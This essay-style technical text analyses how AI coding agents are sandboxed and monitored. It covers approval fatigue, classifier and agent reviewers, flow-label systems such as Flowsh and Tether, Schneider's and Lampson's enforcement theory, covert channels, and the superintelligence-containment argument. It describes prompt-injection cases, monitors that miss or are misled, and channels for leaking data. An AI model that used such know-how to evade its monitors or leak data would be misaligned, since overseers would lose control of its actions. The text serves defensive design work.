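Agents will therefore run into refusals partway through legitimate work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that permissions change with the task and that wider access require explicit authorisation. Products differ in who or what gives that authorisation.

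### A person approves each exception

When Claude Code launched, the agent could read freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could read the commands. Within weeks it saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, a figure the company later updated to 97%. The company gives no sample size or period for the 93%. The rate doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes, since most prompts were probably for harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so some were still supervising it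 in a different way.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not be the only problem, because Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends, whereas a command such as `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

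*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails.

#### Fewer prompts

Anthropic bases the 84% drop in prompts with Claude Code's sandbox on "our internal usage", but doesn't say how it measured the drop, how many people it covered or which tasks they were doing. The figure also doesn't measure prevented harm, only how often users were interrupted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Fewer prompts are therefore more convenient,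 but whether skipping them is safe depends on the policy.

Users could also decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an imaginary day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

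The group with standing rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. The result suggests that cutting prompts isn't enough to improve decisions, but the groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so it doesn't show that fewer prompts caused worse ones.

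### A program outside the sandbox decides

In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. If the sandbox makes a command fail, the model can ask to run it again without the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the response in an interactive terminal session depends mainly on the permission mode:

| Permission mode | Response to a request to leave the sandbox |
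|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of file edits | The user gets a prompt |
| Auto | A classifier evaluates the command |
| Bypass permissions | The command runs without a prompt |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses |

A user's other rules can affect whether a command needs approval to run outside the sandbox. If a user has allowed all commands that begin with `curl`, a program for transferring data, those commands can also run outside the sandbox without a prompt, even though the user may have meant only to avoid a routine question. Anthropic acknowledges that planted instructions or a tired user's approval can cause the outer process to run a command outside the sandbox.

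Auto mode has been the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode's classifier. That version received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't influence the classifier. It also didn't receive the output of tools, where planted instructions usually arrive.

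That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 sampled actions from ordinary work at Anthropic. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the classifier is a big improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

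#### How Codex handles requests for wider access

Codex has separate settings for what commands can do and when the agent must ask for approval. By default, commands can write only in the workspace and can't use the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent can ask to exceed these limits, and that the request goes to the user unless automatic review is on.

With automatic review, a second Codex agent decides whether to grant an exception. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same. If the reviewer refuses, Codex tells the main agent to find a safer approach or stop, and not to use a workaround to get the same result. Three refusals in a row end the agent's turn. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks it. If the reviewer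 fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer's 99% approval rate is higher than that of Claude Code's users, so a high rate alone doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless.

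The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which agents went too far. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead it, and they don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees. The reviewer reviews only requests to cross the boundary, so it misses any harm an agent does within the sandbox.

### No component can grant an exception

The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, as an ordinary Linux user. Anthropic contrasts this design with Claude Code because no outside process had the authority to release a command from the sandbox. *E* was therefore empty for commands, so neither planted instructions nor a tired user could get a command exempted. Users could still widen *P* by sharing a folder or adding a connector to an outside service.

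Anthropic later moved the agent's control program to the host so that Claude could still help when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic says the move had "minimal security impact".

*E* stays empty for shell commands as long as the control program cannot run them elsewhere, and Anthropic describes no way for it to do so. But the agent's file tools also moved to the host, so the lack of exceptions no longer applies to the whole agent.

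Claude Code and Codex can come close to this arrangement. In Claude Code, a strict setting removes the option to retry outside the sandbox, although commands on an exclusion list still run outside it. In Codex, a user can keep the sandbox on and set the approval policy to "never", so the agent has to work within the limits or fail.

### Whose settings take priority

An organisation, a developer and a project's author may all supply settings for the same agent. In Claude Code, an organisation's on/off settings override everyone else's. Anthropic explains that Claude Code instead combines list entries from every source, so a developer can add a folder to the organisation's list of readable places unless an administrator has locked the list.

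A mistake in this order can give authority to the wrong person. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could restore the unsandboxed retry after the developer had turned it off in their personal settings, so whoever wrote the project's files could overrule the developer, whose computer was at risk.

Codex has defaults, which users can change, and requirements, which they can't. If a user's choice conflicts with a requirement, Codex substitutes a permitted value and notifies the user, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. OpenAI (2026) uses a requirement to prevent its own staff from running Codex without a sandbox.

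### Settings processed before consent

A project folder can contain settings that make Claude Code run a program automatically. Claude Code prompts users to confirm that they trust a folder before it works there, but it used to read the folder's settings before showing the prompt. If someone downloaded a stranger's project, the stranger's program could therefore run before the user responded. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of faults in which code ran before the user had consented.

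The startup sequence was at fault because it acted on a policy before anyone with authority had accepted it. Anthropic fixed this by waiting until the user accepts the folder before interpreting or running anything from its settings. Codex can similarly run in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

The repair relies heavily on one answer from the user. Once the user says yes, the project's settings can loosen several of the sandbox's limits unless an administrator has prevented it. Few users are likely to have read those settings before answering.

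### Policy files that fail silently

Companies can control Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, through a central policy file. For the settings it covers, the file overrides users' choices, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). The file uses JSON, a text format in which one missing comma can make the whole file unreadable. In September 2026, GitHub warned that malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced", as Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* reports. An administrator could write a strict policy and see no error even though the policy isn't being enforced.

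GitHub's fix was a validator that checks the file for such mistakes. A valid file can still fail to load or contain the wrong rules, so Convective, a consultancy, recommends starting a new session after every change to see which rules the agent has loaded. It also recommends running a script that attempts forbidden actions, such as reading a denied folder, to confirm that each one fails.

The software can also deny access when its policy is unusable. OpenAI says that if a Codex permission profile has no file rules, Codex keeps file access restricted and shows a warning. Default-deny also helps, because an allow rule that the software can't read grants no access. If the software can't read a deny rule, however, the rule blocks nothing. Claude Code has this weakness in its list of denied network addresses, though a diagnostic command can find entries with unreliable spellings.

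### Too tight to work under, or too loose to protect

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under stricter policies. The strictest policy allowed only listed network destinations, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under this policy, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose 21.4%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop, 7.1 points, but its cost rose 167.3%.

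The policy made seven tasks impossible, which can explain at most 7.9 percentage points of any agent's drop in success rate. Much of the rest may come from how agents react to refusals, since they often kept trying until time ran out or finished with a wrong answer. Removing administrator rights alone lowered the success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex from 71.9% to 56.6%, and adding all the other restrictions lowered it only to 53.9%. The agents didn't know the rules in advance and couldn't request exceptions, so their success rates would probably drop less in a workplace that granted sensible exceptions.

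Users who lose too much work tend to loosen the policy, often far more than the task requires. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of terminal users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Many of the rules covered a language interpreter such as Python, and so in practice allowed almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox.

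OpenAI advises users who see too many harmless requests to adjust the boundary first, by making a specific extra folder writable or allowing a precise command such as `cargo test`. Making the folder writable is safer, because `cargo test` runs a project's tests, which the agent can write. A rule that lets the command run outside the sandbox can therefore also give the agent's own code access to the private key.

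## What can be enforced by watching a process run

Most of the rules so far apply to each request by itself, but some risks depend on the order of requests. A developer may be happy for an agent to read a confidential customer list or install packages from the internet, but object if it contacts a server after reading the list, because it could send the list with the request. To prevent this, a monitor has to track what the process has already done. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out a limit on the rules that any such monitor can enforce.

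### Runs, policies and safety properties

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* considers mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it if its next step would break the policy. Firewalls, security kernels and Anderson's reference monitor all work this way. Tools that analyse a program's text before it runs are outside this class, because their analysis can cover runs that haven't happened.

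An execution, or run, is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. A step can be anything the monitor can observe, such as a memory access or a system call. Since a program may behave differently on different inputs, it has a set of possible runs, Σ. A policy *P* is a predicate on such sets, so *P*(Σ) is true if a program with the runs Σ is acceptable. Schneider defines policies on sets because some reasonable policies compare one run with another.

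A monitor observes only one run, and only the part that has already happened. This restricts the policies it can enforce in three ways:

1. The monitor has to judge each run separately. There must be a test *p* for single runs such that *P*(Σ) is true exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every run σ in Σ. Schneider calls a policy of this form a property.
2. The monitor can't count on what happens later. If a finite run τ fails the test, every continuation of τ must fail too.
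3. The monitor has to act after a finite number of steps. If a run fails the test, some finite beginning of it must already fail.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, often summarised as "nothing bad ever happens". The bad thing must occur at a definite step, and no later step can correct it.

A monitor that can only allow or stop actions can't enforce exactly the rule that an agent must delete any temporary copy it makes of the customer list. A run that stops just after the copying breaks the rule, but a longer run that goes on to delete the copy complies with it. When the process requests the copy, the monitor can't determine whether the deletion will follow. If the monitor allows the copy, the process may crash before deleting it. If the monitor refuses, it stops runs that would have complied with the rule.

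The third condition excludes a rule that the agent must eventually write an entry in an audit log. An endless run with no entry breaks the rule, but no single step does, because the agent could always write the entry next.

Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, later corrected and refined this account. The monitor must also be able to compute its answer, and a program that has done nothing must count as acceptable. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), showed that with these two additions the conditions are necessary and sufficient for monitors that can only allow a step or halt the program.

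Safety properties can also be combined. Several monitors watching the same process together enforce all of their policies, so an action can proceed only if every monitor allows it. Stacked Landlock rulesets work this way.

### No sending after reading

Schneider's main example is a policy that forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor for it is a security automaton, a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. This one has two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the process reads a file. The second state has no rule for sending a message. The monitor stops the process if it tries a step for which the current state has no rule.

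For an agent, it makes sense to count only private files as reads. A short run then looks like this:

| Step | What the process tries to do | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Download a package | No file read | Allowed, state unchanged |
| 2 | Open the customer list | No file read | Allowed, state becomes "file read" |
| 3 | Run the project's tests | File read | Allowed, state unchanged |
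| 4 | Contact the package server again | File read | Refused |

Steps 1 and 4 can be identical requests. An ordinary allowlist would have to allow both or deny both, but this monitor can treat them differently because it has one bit of memory. Schneider's monitor would terminate the process at step 4. A sandbox would more likely return an error and let the process continue, which also satisfies this policy as long as the message isn't sent.

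The automaton recognizes only the reads and sends that its definitions cover. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the definition of sending must include them all. For example, a DNS lookup is a send, and so is printing the customer list, because the output goes to the model.

Someone also has to decide how long the memory lasts. If it lasts for only one command, the agent can copy the list to another file with one command and upload the copy with the next. If it lasts for the whole session, opening one private file cuts off the agent's network access until the session ends.

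### Access control and information flow

Access control is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite step, when the process attempts an operation it has no right to perform. This is still true if the rights change during the run. Schneider treats Lampson's access matrix as the automaton's state, so granting or revoking a right is another step that the policy can allow or forbid.

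Information flow is different. A policy of this kind restricts what someone can infer about one thing, such as a private file, by observing another, such as the messages a program sends. Take a program that reads a private file containing either 0 or 1 and then sends either *A* or *B*. There are four possible runs:

(0, *A*), (0, *B*), (1, *A*), (1, *B*).

A program that always sends *A* has the runs (0, *A*) and (1, *A*), where the first entry is the file's contents and the second is the message. Its message reveals nothing about the file, and neither does that of a program that always sends *B*, so a test that checks runs one at a time has to accept all four of their runs. But it then also accepts a program with the runs (0, *A*) and (1, *B*), whose message reveals the file's contents. No test on single runs can express the policy, so information flow is not a property and therefore not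 a safety property.

A monitor that observes the run (0, *A*) can't distinguish the harmless program from the leaking one. That would require information about what the program would have sent if the file had contained 1.

A monitor can still prevent the flow by enforcing a stricter safety property, one that rules out every leak even if it also rules out some harmless runs. The strictest such property allows no runs at all. A less strict one is "No Send after FileRead", which works because a message sent before the process reads the file can't depend on what the file contains. But it also stops the program that always sends *A*, and the agent that reads the customer list and then tries only to download a package.

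### Monitors that can hold an action back

Schneider's monitors let a step through or stop the program. Ligatti and colleagues studied a stronger kind called edit automata. These can suppress an action while reporting to the program that it succeeded, and can insert actions later on the program's behalf.

Such a monitor can enforce the rule about temporary copies. It puts the copy in a private layer that no other program can read and reports to the process that the copy exists. If the process later deletes the copy, the monitor lets both the copying and the deletion take effect. If the process ends without deleting it, the monitor discards the layer. Databases do something similar with transactions, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

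Ligatti and colleagues show that edit automata can enforce every reasonable policy of a type they call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run obeys such a policy exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings obey it, so the run may break the policy temporarily as long as it keeps returning to compliance. This type includes every safety property and many other policies, such as the rule about the audit log.

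The technique only works if the monitor can fake the action it is holding back. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The monitor can't hold the email back until it observes what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses gates that decide on an agent's tool calls before they take effect. If the facts the gate needs are available and correct, it can enforce only safety properties, and only those its memory can represent. This makes it strictly weaker than an edit automaton. For example, a gate can't enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It can't take back a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops runs in which the confirmation would have come. Letting the gate replace one action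 with another doesn't allow it to enforce any more policies.

A sandbox can stage a command's file changes and accept or reject them when the command ends, but it must allow or block a network request before sending it.

### Actions a monitor can't prevent

Schneider also noticed that some safety properties are impossible to enforce. One example is a rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because the violation happens at a definite moment, when the ten seconds are up. But a monitor can't prevent the violation by terminating a program, because time keeps passing.

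Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general result in 2012. They divide actions into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Two of their rules show the difference:

- **After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time.** A monitor can enforce this. It can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse the login.
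- **The system must deliver within three units of time after a request.** A monitor can't enforce this, because the step that breaks the rule is a tick of the clock.

A policy is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions. Any violation must come from an action the monitor can control, a computer must be able to decide whether a finite run could be the start of an acceptable one, and the empty run must be acceptable.

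To enforce "no Send after FileRead", the monitor must be able to block sends but only needs to observe reads. Another component could open the file, as long as the monitor learned of it before the next send. A rule forbidding private reads after contact with a server would require the monitor to be able to block reads.

Basin and colleagues also ask whether a computer can check in advance that a policy is enforceable. It can if the policy is expressed as a machine with finitely many states, though the check may be slow for large policies. If the machine also has a stack, a simple form of unlimited memory, no algorithm can answer the question for every policy.

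### Lampson's confinement problem

Long before Schneider's paper, Butler Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) how to stop a program from leaking data it is allowed to read. In his scenario, a customer runs someone else's program, called the service, on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its work, but it might pass the data to its owner. Such a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence, whereas a service that does its work badly at least leaves wrong results.

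Lampson wanted a way to confine any program so that it could not leak information, even if some programs no longer worked when confined. An agent's sandbox has the same aim.

Lampson sorts the ways out into three classes:

| Channel | What it is | Lampson's example | A counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anything the system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read | A temporary file | A package service that several agents share |
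| Legitimate | An output that the service is supposed to produce | The bill, of which the owner gets a copy | A request to a permitted server |
| Covert | An effect that nobody intended as a means of communication | The load on the computer | The timing of permitted requests |

A monitor that checks files and connections can prevent many leaks through storage, although Lampson warns that it is hard to identify everything that acts as storage. Covert channels are harder to control because each step may be harmless on its own. For example, a process has to use the processor, and other programs may detect when it does.

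Lampson then proposes rules for confining a program. The program must keep no memory between calls, or it could save data for its owner. If it also made no calls to any other program, a rule called **total isolation**, that would be enough to confine it. Lampson considers total isolation impractical because it forbids even calls to the operating system, which a program needs for almost everything.

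**Transitivity** is a more workable rule. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Landlock follows the same principle by applying a process's restrictions to all its descendants. The chain ends at the operating system, which the customer has to trust not to leak.

**Masking** deals with the remaining channels by requiring that the customer can determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Lampson compares letting customers set their own bill to an ordinary purchase order, though he admits it sounds absurd. The customer calculates the price from the seller's published terms, and the seller can refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system must make the service's visible behaviour match the customer's specification, for example by slowing the service down or adding pointless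 disk activity.

Masking can take a lot of resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests a less demanding option: limiting how fast a covert channel can carry data. This protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a gigabyte would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

The weakness of masking channels is that nobody can be sure of having masked them all. Lampson doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Sandlock's threat model excludes side channels, and Airlock's guarantees exclude some covert channels, which seems honest rather than negligent.

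### Labels that follow the data

The policy "No Send after FileRead" is a crude substitute for controlling information flow because it depends only on whether the process has read a file. A monitor can block fewer harmless runs if it tracks which data a process has read, where the data came from and who may see it. Operating system researchers have built such systems for decades. The Flowsh shell, from November 2026, applies the idea to the commands that AI agents write.

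Flowsh labels each file, each server and the agent's context (the text the model is working from). Each label lists the people or servers allowed to read the data and records whether the data comes from a trusted source. When a command combines data, the result may go only to readers who were allowed to see all of it, so data for {A, B, C} combined with data for {B, C, D} may go only to {B, C}. The result is trusted only if every source was.

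While a command runs, Flowsh keeps one label for the command and everything it starts. If ⊔ stands for combining labels, that label is

ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted).

In *Flowsh*'s evaluation, a command could send a request if its label was still trusted or if the destination was a permitted reader. The command could change protected files, such as startup scripts, only if its label was trusted.

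One of the paper's examples is an agent that compares a confidential design document with research papers from the web. One of these research papers contains hidden instructions to install a package that would send the document to an attacker. Downloading that research paper makes the label untrusted, and opening the document restricts the readers. From then on, Flowsh blocks any request to the attacker's server, whatever program makes it.

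Flowsh checks each network request before sending it. It first pauses the command's processes and reads any outstanding records of opened files, so that the label is up to date. File changes go into a separate layer, and Flowsh checks them when the command ends. If some break the policy, the user can approve or reject all the command's changes together. Flowsh then stores the label with each changed file, where later commands will find it, even in a new session, so an agent can't get rid of a label by copying the data to another file.

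#### Caution and its cost

Flowsh counts every file that a command opens for reading as read in full, and assumes that every input may have influenced every output, without analyzing what the program does with its data. If its records are incomplete, it assumes the command may have read anything. Flowsh therefore enforces a stricter policy in place of an information flow policy, as Schneider's result requires, and this inevitably blocks some harmless actions.

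The evaluation used 17 office-style tasks, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar, and 19 attacks based on those tasks. As soon as an agent read an attacker's planted text, the attacker got full control of what the model wrote. The researchers first gave each system a perfect approver, who approved every action except those the attack had influenced. Then they removed the approver, so each system had to decide alone.

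| System | Tasks completed with the approver | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed alone | Attacks that succeeded alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 96% | 6.7 | 94% | 51 of 51 |
| Typical sandbox | 76% | 5.7 | 76% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0 | 47% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 61% | 1.8 | 35% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88% | 1.2 | 59% | 0 of 40 |

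The typical sandbox combined settings from Claude Code's local and cloud versions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Flowsh with the approver needed 0.4 approvals per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the unrestricted system, but it completed 68% of task runs rather than 78%.

Without an approver, Flowsh failed where the theory predicts. It completed all 18 runs of tasks that used only trusted data and all six runs with untrusted but public data. When a task involved both untrusted and confidential data, it completed only six of 27 runs. Useful office work often involves both, so for many users the last result matters most.

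The approver also did much better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who missed most of the dangerous commands. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first approval request was for the attack itself. People might do better with fewer, more informative prompts, but the researchers didn't test this with people.

Flowsh took 0.4 to 1 second per command, compared with less than 0.1 second without restrictions, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. It ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, so an agent can't leave a server running in the background. It also gives everything from a server the same label, so a company's own pages on GitHub are labeled the same as a stranger's.

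The policy's exception for trusted data worries me more than these limits. If an agent has read nothing untrusted, the tested policy lets it send confidential data anywhere. In Anthropic's phishing test, the employee typed in the attacker's instructions, so the agent's context would probably have counted as trusted. Flowsh might then have stopped the upload or allowed it, depending on how the credentials file was labeled. *Flowsh* notes that removing the exception would cover such cases but would also lead to more approval requests.

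#### Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a similar system from the same month, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests until they pass a policy check. In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether blocks the second because the report now carries the inventory's label.

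With one policy for all tasks, Tether blocked every attack that Sistla and colleagues counted as within scope. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. They excluded attacks that break no rule about data flow, as well as attacks that pass through things Tether can't trace in detail, such as databases and background programs, although Tether can block all contact with those. Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so a policy's author can prove some general facts about it.

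### Is containing a superintelligence incomputable?

All these monitors enforce rules about what a process does. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from a much broader goal, preventing harm to humans, and concludes that total containment is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society publicized the work as *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. If the argument applied to sandboxes, no sandbox could be sound for a sufficiently capable AI.

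The argument has three premises:

- A superintelligent machine is a program *R* that receives the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output.
- *R* can simulate any computer program on any input, and has at least one operation that harms humans and takes a finite time.
- The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

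The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program *T* and input *I*, whether *T* eventually halts on *I*. Suppose an algorithm, Harm, could always determine whether a program will harm humans. We could give it a program that runs *T* on *I* and then performs a harmful operation. This program does harm exactly when *T* halts, so Harm would also determine whether *T* halts. Since no algorithm can do that for every *T* and *I*, Harm can't exist.

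#### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The proof is valid, but the usual reply is that its scope is limited. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Engineers predict the behaviour of particular programs every day. The survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also notes this limit, though it is pessimistic about containment.

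CSER adds that developers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. That may be a good idea for some systems, but it doesn't help much with coding agents, whose job is to write and run new programs. A sandbox for a coding agent has to handle arbitrary code.

#### Predicting harm and refusing a request

A better reply is that a sandbox doesn't have to predict anything. If the program from the proof runs in a sandbox whose policy forbids the harmful operation, the enforcement layer can let *T* run indefinitely. Either *T* never halts and the program never reaches the harmful operation, or *T* halts, the program requests the operation, and the layer refuses. Both outcomes are safe, and nobody has to find out whether *T* halts. In Schneider's terms, the policy is a safety property, and an automaton with a single state can enforce it.

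The proof depends on this kind of isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues say that running *T* can't harm anyone because a Turing machine, the abstract computer in Turing's result, is isolated from the outside world. Before giving the proof, they suppose that a perfect container exists and ask whether experts could test the AI inside it and decide when to let it out. The theorem is about that decision, and it shows that no general test can determine in advance whether a program will be harmless once it has access to the world, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to approve programs by inspecting them.

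Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment also requires more than soundness, because the control strategy must both stop every harmful program and let every harmless one act. A sandbox that refuses all outside access meets the first requirement without any difficult computation, but fails the second. They acknowledge that complete isolation would make the AI useless. They also accept that approximate methods exist, and correctly say that these would leave some rate of error, but the errors needn't be harmful. A monitor can be designed to err only by refusing too much, as Flowsh is meant to do within the channels it watches.

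#### Where the argument still applies

The proof treats harm as a single named operation that a monitor could recognise, but in practice harm seldom takes that form. An agent with permission to send email may persuade somebody to do something dangerous, or it may write a program with a hidden flaw that a company installs months later. The system calls involved look the same as those behind harmless emails and programs. To refuse only the harmful ones, a monitor would have to predict what happens outside the sandbox. The theorem's pessimistic conclusion seems justified there, though the monitor would fail because it knows too little about the world long before undecidability became the limit.

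A designer can forbid a whole class of actions, such as all email, but this also blocks the harmless ones. Alternatively, a model or a person can judge each case, as the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex do. Ray shows the limits of judging each case, using the rule that an agent must never email personal information to an unapproved recipient. Deciding whether a text contains personal information takes judgement, so the model or person will sometimes be wrong. For any given rate of missed violations, no rule based on the same information can reduce the rate of wrongly blocked messages below a certain minimum.

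Even that limit assumes that the judge's decisions don't affect what the agent does next. Real agents often respond to a refusal by trying something else, so a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples may be a poor predictor of its accuracy in use.

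## Checking a program's code before it runs

Schneider's limits on monitors don't apply to a tool that reads a program's code before the program runs. The main technique that relies on such a tool is software fault isolation, which confines code to an assigned region of memory by making every memory access and every jump stay inside it. (A jump makes the processor continue from a different instruction.)

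Suppose an application holds the developer's private key in memory and loads a plug-in that a stranger wrote. The plug-in runs inside the application's process, so it can read the key without making a system call that the kernel could refuse. The application could run the plug-in in a separate process, but then every exchange between the two would take much longer.

In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues wanted to avoid the delay of communicating between processes. One of their examples was POSTGRES, a database that lets users add their own functions, where one faulty function could corrupt everyone's data. On one of their test machines, calling confined code in the same process took about 1.1 microseconds, while sending one byte to another process and back took 205.

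### Forcing an address into a region

Imagine a tiny computer whose memory addresses run from 0 to 255, so that each address has eight bits. The plug-in may use only the 16 addresses from 64 to 79, which all begin with 0100 in binary. The region's base is 64, and its mask is 15, or 0000 1111. Before each memory access, two extra instructions turn the requested address *a* into

*a′* = (*a* AND mask) OR base.

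The AND keeps only the last four bits of the address, and the OR puts 0100 in front of them.

| Address requested | In binary | After AND with 15 | After OR with 64 | Address used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (inside) | 0100 0110 | 0000 0110 | 0100 0110 | 70 |
| 200 (outside) | 1100 1000 | 0000 1000 | 0100 1000 | 72 |

An address inside the region stays the same. If part of the key is at address 200, a plug-in that tries to read it gets its own data from address 72 instead, with no error message. A faulty plug-in may damage its own data, but it can't read or change anyone else's. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that stops the program at a bad address, which helps developers find bugs but needs four extra instructions instead of two.

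A plug-in could jump straight to the memory access and skip the calculation. To make this harmless, the memory access takes its address from a register (a storage slot in the processor) that only the added instructions may change. If the plug-in skips them, the register still holds an address inside the region.

Jumps need the same treatment, with a separate region for code so that the plug-in can't overwrite its own instructions. The plug-in also can't be allowed to make system calls directly, because the kernel would give it all the authority of the application's process. Instead, it has to request each call from trusted code in the application, which can deny the request.

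### From source code to a running program

Software fault isolation usually takes four steps:

1. A compiler, or a tool that rewrites the compiler's output, adds the address calculations.
2. A checker reads the finished machine code. It rejects the program if any memory access or jump lacks its protection, or if the code contains a forbidden instruction such as a system call.
3. A loader puts the program in its region.
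4. The operating system makes the code read-only and prevents the processor from running data as code.

Safety doesn't depend on the compiler, which can be faulty or even malicious, because the checker examines the compiled program. If the compiler leaves out a required calculation, the checker rejects the program. The checker has to be trusted, since a mistake there could let in an unsafe program that no later step would catch.

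Trusting a checker instead of a compiler is worthwhile because compilers are very large. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) reports that LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, has over two million lines of code and hundreds of known bugs that produce wrong machine code. The core of Yedidia's checker has 300 lines. It relies on a larger program to decode the instructions, but the two together are still much closer to what Anderson meant by small enough to verify.

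As with the halting problem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would ever leave its region. The checker instead checks whether the code follows a pattern that makes leaving impossible. It therefore rejects many harmless programs, including most compiled in the ordinary way.

Step 4 makes this the clearest example of a guarantee about a fixed process. The code that runs is the code the checker examined, so the checker's result holds for every input the program might receive.

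### Native Client and RockSalt

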